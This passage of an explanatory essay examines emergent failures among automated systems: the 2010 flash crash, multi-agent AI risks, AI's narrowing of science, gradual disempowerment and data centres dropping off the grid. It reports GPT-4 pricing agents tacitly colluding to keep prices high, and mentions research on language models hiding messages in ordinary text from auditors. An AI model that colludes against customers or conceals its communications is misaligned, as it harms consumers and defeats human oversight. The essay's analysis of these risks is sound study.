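On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The text may not cover Maven, because Maven recommends targets for people to approve, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

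Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, also discussed AI that month in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks includes that agreement.

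Bessent's rule would require little even if it were written down. EconoTimes reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. If he is right, the strike would have complied with a rule that humans must be involved. To protect a school like the one in Minab, the rule would also have to state how recent the evidence for a target must be and who must supply it.

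## The 2010 flash crash and markets of interacting programs

Nobody can approve individual trades when programs make thousands of them in a few seconds, whereas an officer may have a minute or two to approve a target. In the "flash crash" on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, trading programs helped push US share prices down by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, and most prices recovered almost as quickly. Before they recovered, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The programs followed fixed rules and were far simpler than today's AI agents. They also belonged to many competing firms, whereas a single company ran the robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco.

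### From 2:32 to 3:00 pm

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US share trading, investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises US futures trading. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their joint report. Investors had been nervous all day about Greece's debts, and many buyers had already withdrawn from the market.

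The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The company had set its program to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of similar size, it had combined manual trading with programs that also took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the 75,000 sold this time.

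High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts. These firms use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they rarely hold more than 3,000 or 4,000 contracts at once. They built up a holding of about 3,300, then sold 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. The E-mini lost about 3 per cent in those four minutes. Other firms bought E-minis and sold the matching shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.

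Too few investors wanted to buy and hold, so the high-frequency programs increasingly traded with one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in the market, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent in those seconds.

Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, described for the SEC how the buyers disappeared. Outstanding buy orders fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40, and about 1,000 a few minutes later.

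At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, paused trading for five seconds after the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second. CME's chief executive gave the details in Donohue (2010), *Statement of Craig S. Donohue*. The exchange kept accepting new orders during the pause, so buyers could place orders before trading resumed. The price then rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

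Individual shares were still falling. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically after large price moves, and their staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. Many firms traded less or withdrew. For some sell orders, no bids were left except placeholders of a cent, which firms had posted only because the rules required them always to quote a price. Over 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold for within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price. By about 3:00, most prices were back to normal.

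### How the selling fed on itself

The fall in the E-mini was a feedback loop in which each program reacted to conditions that the others had helped create:

1. The mutual fund's program sold contracts to high-frequency traders, among others.
2. The high-frequency programs reached their usual holding limits and resold the contracts, often to each other.
3. Every resale added to the trading volume.
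4. The fund's program, which followed volume, sold faster.
5. The price fell, and buyers who might have kept the contracts held back.
6. With fewer buyers left, each further sale pushed the price down more. This set off "stop orders", which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level.

The 9 per cent rule was the weak point because it used trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 900. If high-frequency programs then resell each of the 10,000 contracts three times, volume rises to 40,000 and the program sells 3,600, although no new investor has entered the market.

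Stop orders made the end of the fall especially steep. According to Donohue, the final six points of the fall happened in five thousandths of a second, with about 400 contracts traded.

### What each overseer could see

Every firm had someone responsible for its programs, but these people mainly got feedback about their own part of the market. The fund's traders could see the price falling and could have stopped their program, but they had no way to see that much of the volume it was following came from the same contracts being resold repeatedly. The public list of orders was also misleading. Berman found that the number of orders close to the current price had stayed stable for most of the afternoon while orders further away were vanishing.

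A risk manager at a high-frequency firm would have seen a program that kept its holdings small, as intended. Staff at the firms that withdrew from the stock market told the SEC they hadn't known whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. Stopping was prudent for each firm in either case, but when many stopped at once, the market lost the buyers it needed. When Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23 per cent, too few traders felt confident enough to buy them, and a minute later the shares were down 36 per cent.

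The exchanges had a wider view, but only of their own markets. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture. Donohue believed that orders then moved to exchanges without this safeguard, where prices kept falling and Accenture reached one cent. He told regulators that "our markets functioned properly", which was fair as a description of CME but not of the whole system. The SEC needed three months to collect and align the share-trading data.

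The fund might have prevented this crash by giving its program a minimum price, which counts against calling the crash a purely emergent failure. However, the size and speed of the fund's sale were dangerous only because of the state of the market, which the fund could not fully observe. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 in the six minutes after it, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising.

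### The dispute over causes

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), who had access to the CFTC's trading records, supported much of the official account in *The Flash Crash*. They concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. When a price was about to move, the high-frequency traders' programs tended to take the last contracts available at the old price before slower traders could. This speeds up price changes slightly on a calm day, but on 6 May it used up orders that were already scarce.

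Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, offer suggestive evidence for a different weakness. Traders normally keep a share's price similar on all exchanges by buying where it is cheap and selling where it is expensive. If they stop, a large seller has to rely on the buyers on one exchange. In their summary for INSEAD Knowledge, the researchers report that prices on different exchanges were no longer aligned just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first.

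In 2015 the US government also blamed an individual, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his bedroom in his parents' house in London. He used "spoofing", which means placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. A large spoof sell order makes other traders expect the price to fall. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program ran for over four hours on the day of the crash, and its orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the E-mini. Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers, and had to pay more than $38 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020, after he had helped the authorities pursue other spoofers.

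His guilt does not show that he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a third paper titled *The Flash Crash*, analysed the complete list of orders and found it highly unlikely that he had. His orders were several steps away from the current price, and orders that far away had almost no measurable effect on later prices. He also cancelled them at 2:40, just before the steepest fall. But the researchers concede that nobody can now rule out an indirect effect, which he could have had if other firms' programs reacted to distant orders. They think the fund's sale in an already nervous market is enough to explain the crash.

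Sarao's case also shows a limit of CME's review. Six weeks after the crash, the exchange's investigators had found no evidence of improper or illegal activity by anyone in its markets.

Aldrich and colleagues also question the role of the five-second pause. During the crash, the public price feed reported trades with a growing delay. Shortly after the pause, when the delay had reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these trades as delayed. The labels might have restored traders' confidence even without the pause. A single event can't show that the pause caused the recovery, even though it came at exactly the right moment.

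### Controls for a whole market

Exchanges and regulators responded mostly with controls that act on prices, whoever is trading.

| Control | How it works | On 6 May 2010 | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in one product | Stops trading briefly after a sharp move | Stopped the E-mini for five seconds | From June 2010, a five-minute pause for large companies' shares that moved 10 per cent in five minutes |
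| Price band | Blocks trades outside a set range but allows others | US shares had no common system of bands | US exchanges adopted "limit up/limit down" bands |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Stops all share trading after a fall in an index | Did not act, because the fall was too small | Lower thresholds: 7, 13 and 20 per cent |
| Cancelled trades | Exchanges undo trades at absurd prices | Undid trades at least 60 per cent off | Clearer rules on which trades to cancel |

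These controls do not require anyone to understand the programs. An exchange can stop a dangerous fall in prices without knowing which firm started it or whether any firm did something wrong. A supervisor who watches only one program can correct its faults, but might need to stop it for reasons that can be seen only by looking at the rest of the market.

Cancelling trades can also harm a firm that behaved sensibly. If a trader buys a falling share and resells it at a normal price, and the exchange then cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold a share they never owned. Some firms withdrew from the market on 6 May partly because they feared this. Price bands are less disruptive here because they prevent trades at absurd prices.

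The controls can also interact badly with each other. On 24 August 2015, after a sell-off that began with worries about China, safeguards delayed the opening of many shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares, were already open. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes how their prices plunged, setting off 1,278 trading pauses, while traders lacked prices for nearly half of the underlying shares. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* puts the number of funds and similar products affected at 327. Each safeguard worked as designed, but together they made it harder to tell what the funds were worth.

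The market-wide breaker had a much better record in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 triggered it four times in eight trading days, stopping US share trading for 15 minutes each time. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of exchanges, the industry's self-regulator and advisers from large financial firms, so it was partly judging its own work. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares trading around the halts and finds more mixed effects. Prices swung more just after trading resumed, but investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest.

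A pause works best against a fall that feeds on itself, because it interrupts the selling that prompts more selling. It can do little about a fall caused by bad news. On 16 March 2020 the index hit the 7 per cent limit one second after the market opened, and it still ended the day 12 per cent down.

South Korea used both narrow and broad controls repeatedly in 2026. On 15 October its exchange suspended only program trading, for five minutes (The Korea Times, *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). Three and a half hours later the main index was down 8 per cent, and the exchange halted all share trading for 20 minutes. Chen and Sun (2026), in *韩国股市暴跌 年内第十次触发熔断机制*, counted this as the tenth such halt of the year, but The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) gave the same number for a halt on 6 November. Investors were selling chip-makers'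 shares partly because they doubted that spending on AI would pay off, and stopping the programs could not remove that doubt.

### Three ways for AI agents to fail together

AI agents also act on each other's results, and they can be far more flexible than a rule to sell 9 per cent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three kinds of failure according to what the agents want and whether they cooperate:

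- **Miscoordination** happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together. For example, two coding agents fixing the same fault may overwrite each other's changes.
- **Conflict** happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, often with a result that is worse for all of them. Two purchasing agents might keep outbidding each other for a part that neither urgently needs.
- **Collusion** happens when agents do cooperate but should not, such as when sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense.

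The flash crash was closest to conflict. The firms had competing interests, and each protected itself in a way that made the market worse for most of them.

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simple model of how individually harmless actions can add up to harm. Each agent *i* pushes some quantity by α*ᵢ*, which is useful up to a threshold *a* but harmful beyond it. The danger arises when every α*ᵢ* is smaller than *a* but their sum is larger. Suppose a market can absorb sales of 10,000 contracts a minute, and five funds each have an agent that sells 3,000. Each agent would pass a safety test on its own, but together they sell 15,000. Manheim calls this "accidental steering". It can happen even when no agent is malicious or faulty, because each acts without information about what the others are doing.

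### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first published in 2024, the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested for collusion by having GPT-4, now several generations old, set prices in a simulated market. An agent with the market to itself found roughly the most profitable price, as a competent human seller would.

The researchers then put two agents in competition. They told each agent to maximise its long-run profit and showed it past prices, but did not tell it to collude or let it message the other. The agents settled on prices above the fairly low level that two competing sellers should reach by undercutting each other. The researchers traced this partly to the agents avoiding moves that could start a price war. Small changes in the wording of the instructions greatly affected how high prices went.

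Someone overseeing only one of the agents would probably have missed the problem. Its owner would have seen a program that followed instructions and earned a good profit, and would have found no secret agreement because the program had sent no messages. A regulator could detect the high prices by comparing both sellers' prices with those a competitive market would produce.

Something similar may already have happened with simpler software. Hammond and colleagues include German petrol stations among their case studies of collusion. Economists found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only after both had adopted pricing software.

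Agents that can talk to each other could also collude. *Colosseum* (2026) is a method for auditing collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate on a task, and other researchers have studied whether language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text. If they can, reading the agents' conversations will not be enough to detect collusion, and an auditor would also have to check whether the agents' joint results are worse than honest cooperation would have produced.

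### How far the comparison with trading programs holds

The mechanism carries over quite well to AI agents. In both cases, a program reacts to conditions that other programs have changed, and its owner sees only part of the loop. Agents may be more likely than trading programs to make the same move at the same time, because many companies build theirs on the same few models. If one agent misreads a news report and cancels an order, thousands of others might do the same.

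The comparison is weakest on testing. Anyone who knew the 9 per cent rule could calculate how many contracts the fund's program would sell at a given volume. There is no such formula for a language-model agent, as the effect of small changes in GPT-4's instructions showed. Simulations with many agents are therefore more necessary than they were for trading programs, but also less reliable. However, unlike the fund's program, a language model can consider whether its action makes sense, and might notice that a price of one cent is absurd.

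Agents also act more slowly than trading programs, typically taking seconds or minutes per action rather than thousandths of a second, so people have more time to step in. The extra time helps only if someone is watching the agents' combined effect and has the authority to stop all the agents involved.

A stock exchange has that authority because every trade in its market passes through it, and a change in price can trigger a pause automatically. A company whose agents share a codebase could copy this arrangement, for example by freezing all changes for ten minutes whenever agents undo each other's work more than a set number of times an hour. It wouldn't need to find out first which agent was at fault. Agents from different companies that deal with each other by email or on the open web have no exchange between them, so nobody can pause them all or cancel a message that its recipient has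 already acted on.

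## AI in scientific research, from the single scientist to the whole field

Nobody can pause a scientific field the way a stock exchange can pause trading when prices fall too fast. Scientists largely choose their own topics, and more and more of them use AI in their work. Even if every study is sound and properly checked, thousands of scientists with similar tools could still concentrate on the same few problems.

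### What 41 million papers show

Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*, 2026). They left out computer science and mathematics, where most papers that develop AI methods appear.

They trained a language model to classify whether research had used AI, based on the paper's title and abstract. To test the model, 12 experts labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts per paper. The model achieved an F1 score of 0.875 against the experts' majority labels. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that the model flagged, and a perfect score is 1. In the full collection, the model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 per cent.

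| Measure | With AI, compared with without |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist per year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per scientist per year | 4.84 times as many |
| Average time until a junior scientist first leads a project | 7.33 years instead of 8.70 |
| Average team size | 5.57 people instead of 6.90 |
| Range of topics in a sample of papers | 4.63 per cent narrower |
| Citations among papers that build on the same work | 22 per cent less frequent |

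The first three rows explain why a scientist would want to use AI. The teams are smaller mainly because they include fewer junior scientists, so there may be fewer places for newcomers, even though those who use AI advance faster.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a second language model that gives each paper a position in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a discipline, calculated their average position *c*, and measured the distance from there to the most remote paper:

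range = max ‖*pᵢ* − *c*‖

Here *pᵢ* is the position of paper *i*. They did the same for 1,000 papers without AI and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The AI papers had a narrower range in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

The last row of the table shows how much scientists respond to one another. If five papers cite the same original study, there can be up to ten citations among the five. The researchers found that the share of these possible citations that existed was 22 per cent lower when the original study had used AI. Many people were working on the same popular result without engaging with each other.

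The papers citing an AI paper cover slightly more ground than those citing a paper without AI, so a single AI paper does not seem to narrow the work that follows it. The narrowing appears only across many AI papers and cannot be found by examining them one at a time.

### What the study cannot show about cause

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish whether AI caused the scientists' success. Scientists with more money, staff or ambition may have adopted AI earlier.

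The study identifies AI users by their papers, which could also exaggerate the gap. Suppose every paper had a 1 per cent chance of involving AI. A scientist with one paper would have a 1 per cent chance of counting as a user, compared with 26 per cent for a scientist with 30 papers. Productive scientists would therefore be overrepresented among the users even if AI made no difference to their work. The gap remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, which makes it more likely that AI helped, but they could not match people on everything that matters.

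The 4.63 per cent comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. This is easy to misread because the paper's abstract uses the wording AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". AI papers may also lie closer together partly because their titles and abstracts share terms such as "neural network". Comparing them with papers that share some other technique, such as X-ray crystallography, would help to show how much of the difference is specific to AI.

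Most of the evidence concerns older techniques for finding patterns in data, not chatbots. The study also misses any use of AI that scientists don't mention in their titles and abstracts, such as asking a chatbot to fix code. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reviews these findings and describes AI's net effect on scientific creativity as theoretically ambiguous, since AI may make familiar areas easier to explore while discouraging scientists from searching further away.

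### How good individual choices can narrow a field

Hao and colleagues looked for reasons why scientists use AI more on some topics than on others. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost nothing to do with it, but the amount of available data seemed to matter a great deal. This suggests how a field could narrow:

1. AI works best on problems with plenty of data. AlphaFold, for example, learned to predict the shapes of proteins from the many shapes that scientists had already worked out.
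2. A scientist who picks such a problem gets results sooner, and publishes and advances faster.
3. Colleagues can use the same data and tools, so it is cheap for them to follow.
4. Their work produces more data on the same problem, which makes AI still more useful there.
5. Questions with little data, such as how some natural phenomena began, look slow and risky by comparison, and fewer people take them up.

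The evidence is better for the first two steps than for the rest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs have tended to come in fields with good data.

Chatbots could also draw scientists towards the same topics. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists. It found that those exploring new directions often ask ChatGPT what to investigate. If thousands of people ask the same model similar questions, many may get similar suggestions, though the study did not test this.

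More research on one topic need not mean less on others. Suppose a field has 100 scientists who each write one paper a year, 40 of them on a topic with plenty of data and 60 on various topics with little. If AI triples output on the first topic only, its 40 scientists write 120 papers a year, and the other topics' share of the field's papers falls from 60 to 33 per cent. Those topics still get 60 papers a year, so the field has lost no research on them.

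Now suppose that 30 of the 60 switch to the first topic because it offers better careers. The field publishes 240 papers, of which 210 are on that topic, and the other topics get half as much research as before. We cannot tell these two situations apart from the 4.63 per cent figure, because it comes from comparing samples of equal size. To do so, researchers would have to follow individual scientists and see whether they abandon topics with little data when they start to use AI.

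The second situation could be an emergent failure, a harm that arises from how sound parts interact. No scientist made an error, and more careful work by each of them would not restore the lost research. How much harm the narrowing does is less certain. Hao and colleagues point out that overlapping work can help scientists replicate results and reach practical solutions sooner. Survey evidence is also mixed. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, scientists reported a tilt towards safer questions but also more insights from other fields.

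### Peer review when output grows

Peer review is science's own system of oversight. A journal's editor sends a manuscript to a few experts, who look for errors and recommend that the journal accept it, reject it or ask for changes. If someone finds a serious error after publication, the journal can retract the paper.

Peer review is local oversight, because reviewers judge one manuscript at a time. A reviewer can reject a faulty paper on a crowded topic, but if the paper is sound, she has little reason to ask what research its authors might have done instead. Funders see more of the field and have more influence over it, since they can reserve money for neglected questions or for collecting new kinds of data.

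Peer review also depends on having enough reviewers. Most reviewers are scientists who write papers themselves, so when output per scientist rises, each has more to review. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI write 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, and that their teams are smaller (5.57 authors on average, compared with 6.90), which leaves fewer people per paper to share the reviewing. If everyone worked this way and each paper needed as many reviews as before, each scientist would have about 3.7 times as much to review (3.02 × 6.90 ÷ 5.57). The real increase would probably be smaller, because AI may account for only part of the gap in output.

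Scientists already seem to be falling behind on checking results. The 637 American and British scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time into more research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that the scientists also spend some of the saved time checking AI's output. These are the scientists' own estimates, collected by companies that sell AI, though the growing backlog does not make those companies' products look better.

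AI could help review papers as well as write them. A journal might use it to check statistics or find inconsistencies before a person reads the manuscript. But if the author and the reviewer rely on the same model, they may miss the same errors.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts at once, written by an unreleased AI model. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the roughly 4,000 unsolved problems OpenAI had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI estimated each result had taken as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

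OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours later, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a related construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The quick withdrawals show that checking after publication can catch errors, but they do not provide an error rate, because nobody could have read all 722 closely in a day.

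Mathematicians can check proofs in a way that doesn't depend on the number of human readers. An author or an AI model writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then tests whether each step follows from the previous ones and the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if an error such as a wrong sign breaks a step. Some of OpenAI's results had no formal proof, and Chen reports that the level of verification varied between results.

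Formal checking greatly increases how much work people can oversee. Suppose that half of the 722 manuscripts had no formal proof and that an expert needed a week to check each of them. Checking those 361 manuscripts would take one person about seven years. For the others, the computer checks the proof, and a person mainly has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one the paper describes. That still takes some care, because any theorem about all even prime numbers greater than two would pass the check, since no such numbers exist. But reading a statement is far quicker than reading a long proof, and an AI model that can write formal proofs adds to the capacity for checking as well as to the work that needs it.

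Few other sciences can copy this solution. A computer can check the calculations in a biology paper, but not whether someone contaminated the samples. Stanford HAI notes that testing results by experiment is still slow and expensive. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that AI has so far helped scientists less in the laboratory than at their desks. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

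Some mathematicians objected to the release for reasons other than errors. The day after the release, a group whose Chinese name translates as the Human Mathematics Association said mathematicians had not asked for the work and called publishing more than 700 documents at once a display of power. It urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding. Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, shared the statement.

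Checking proofs by computer cannot resolve this objection, because mathematicians could verify every proof and still have less say over which problems their field works on, and perhaps understand the answers less.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about whole societies. They think people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power, as AI replaces human work in one role after another. They focus on the economy, culture and the state, but note that research would be open to an analogous argument. Their case has six steps:

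1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over much of that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
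5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one can spread. A company can use its wealth to change the law, for instance, and then use the new law to become wealthier.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices, so even a dictator has a reason to keep many of them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to countries funded by oil, where governments depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Culture has had a similar safeguard. An idea that ruined its believers usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

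Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to a faster rival that lets AI decide, and a country may fear falling behind others. Each replacement can therefore be sensible for whoever makes it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems "may continue to function as requested locally" while society as a whole moves away from human interests. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise describes a loss of control that builds up from many local, often rational, decisions to delegate.

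Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would shift the burden from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for money, but the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

### Would everyone lose power, and would nobody resist?

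*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical response, accepts much of this but doubts that all humans would become powerless. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own companies, land and shares and receive the income from them. These owners would also decide what to buy, so culture would still have to please them. The response therefore considers it much more likely that a few people would end up with extreme power.

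Another question in the critique is why political leaders and heads of AI companies would let themselves lose control if they had honest and highly capable AI advisers. These leaders are few and would have strong reasons to cooperate. If the advisers were not honest, the danger would come mainly from misaligned AI, which is a more familiar problem.

In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* partly answers this. Even if everyone had a faithful AI representative, these representatives might not be able to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. In an arms race, for example, AI diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might find cleverer ways to commit their own side in advance and make a settlement impossible. The co-author is uncertain, and thinks the answer depends mainly on whether such problems get easier or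 harder when everyone becomes smarter.

The objection about concentrated power seems right, because the six steps explain how most people could lose influence better than how everyone could. But that outcome would still be a disaster for most people, and it would not require anyone to plan a coup. The critique acknowledges that this route to concentrated power differs from a deliberate power grab.

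Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that slows it down. People form movements, parties and unions, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. The mathematicians' call to stop working with OpenAI is a small example of such resistance.

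Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances, mainly to explain how they could fail. They expect those who resist to eventually lose out to those who do not. This is plausible for a company with many competitors, but less convincing for voters, who can change the rules for all competitors at once, as long as governments still need their votes.

A gradual process would also leave time to respond, as the critique points out. People can use that time only if they notice what is happening, so Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, for example, how many major company decisions are made mostly by AI systems and how much popular content is still created by people. Science funders could collect a similar figure by asking applicants whether a person or an AI system first proposed the research question.

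## Data centres that leave the power grid together

AI models run in data centres, and a large data centre can use as much electricity as a city. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a fault on a single power line led many data centres in Northern Virginia to switch to backup power almost at once. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand, as much as a large power station produces. This case concerns AI's infrastructure rather than a model's behaviour, because the data centres would have reacted in the same way whatever their computers were doing.

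### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes standards for the high-voltage grid, investigated the incident. According to its *Incident Review* of January 2025, the incident began when a lightning arrestor, which protects equipment from surges, failed and short-circuited the line. Automatic switches disconnected the line, then reconnected it several times in case the fault had cleared. This often works because many faults clear by themselves, as when a branch falls off a wire. This fault was permanent, so every reconnection caused another short circuit. Each time, the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal for about a twentieth of a second.

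| Dip | Seconds after the first | Cause | Effect on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Arrestor fails | |
| 2 | 0.5 | Switches reconnect both ends of the line | |
| 3 | 15.9 | Second attempt at one end | About 1,260 MW leaves and stays away for hours |
| 4 | 21.3 | Second attempt at the other end | |
| 5 | 76.2 | Third attempt at the first end | |
| 6 | 81.7 | Third attempt at the other end | |

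The review's text links the large loss to the third reconnection attempt, but its timetable shows the third dip came with the second attempt.

The third dip mattered because many data centres count dips. NERC found that their controls move the whole site to backup power after a certain number of dips within a set time, typically three within a minute. The site stays on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. In its March slides, NERC (2025) called this a "3 strikes you're out" approach.

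The rule is sensible for a single owner, because the batteries only have to carry the computers through a brief disturbance or until a diesel generator starts, and repeated dips may mean a longer outage is coming. The computers kept running, as the owners wanted, and the switches on the line cleared every fault correctly.

The problem came from how two timers interacted. If the switches had waited 45 seconds longer before their second attempt, no three dips would have fallen within the same minute, and a counter with the typical setting would not have reacted. However, a longer wait leaves customers on the line without power for longer. NERC now advises grid companies to consider how data centres will react when setting these delays.

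### Why losing demand is dangerous

Power lines store almost no energy, so power stations have to produce as much as customers use at every moment. If a lot of demand disappears, the stations briefly keep producing the same amount. The surplus makes their generators spin faster, which raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines.

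Latitude Media's *As more data center trip off the grid, ride-through rules gain steam* explains that a large enough rise can damage equipment or make power stations disconnect to protect themselves, which could lead to a wider blackout. Engineers have long planned for the sudden loss of a power station, but not for the loss of this much demand.

In 2024 the grid recovered easily. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above its nominal value, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage.

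The largest such event so far came two years later. On 22 July 2026 a mechanical failure took another line in Northern Virginia out of service. According to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, data centres using 2,970 MW then switched to backup power, which made the voltage rise. The rise caused a second group using 1,099 MW to leave the grid too. Demand across PJM's region fell by nearly 4 per cent, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. That fall is slightly smaller than the combined total for the two groups, whose figures are preliminary. Operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, while NERC's standards allow 30.

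The second group shows how the problem can make itself worse. Leaving the grid was prudent for each site but worsened conditions for those that remained. The same was true of the trading firms that withdrew during the flash crash.

### The same setting at many sites

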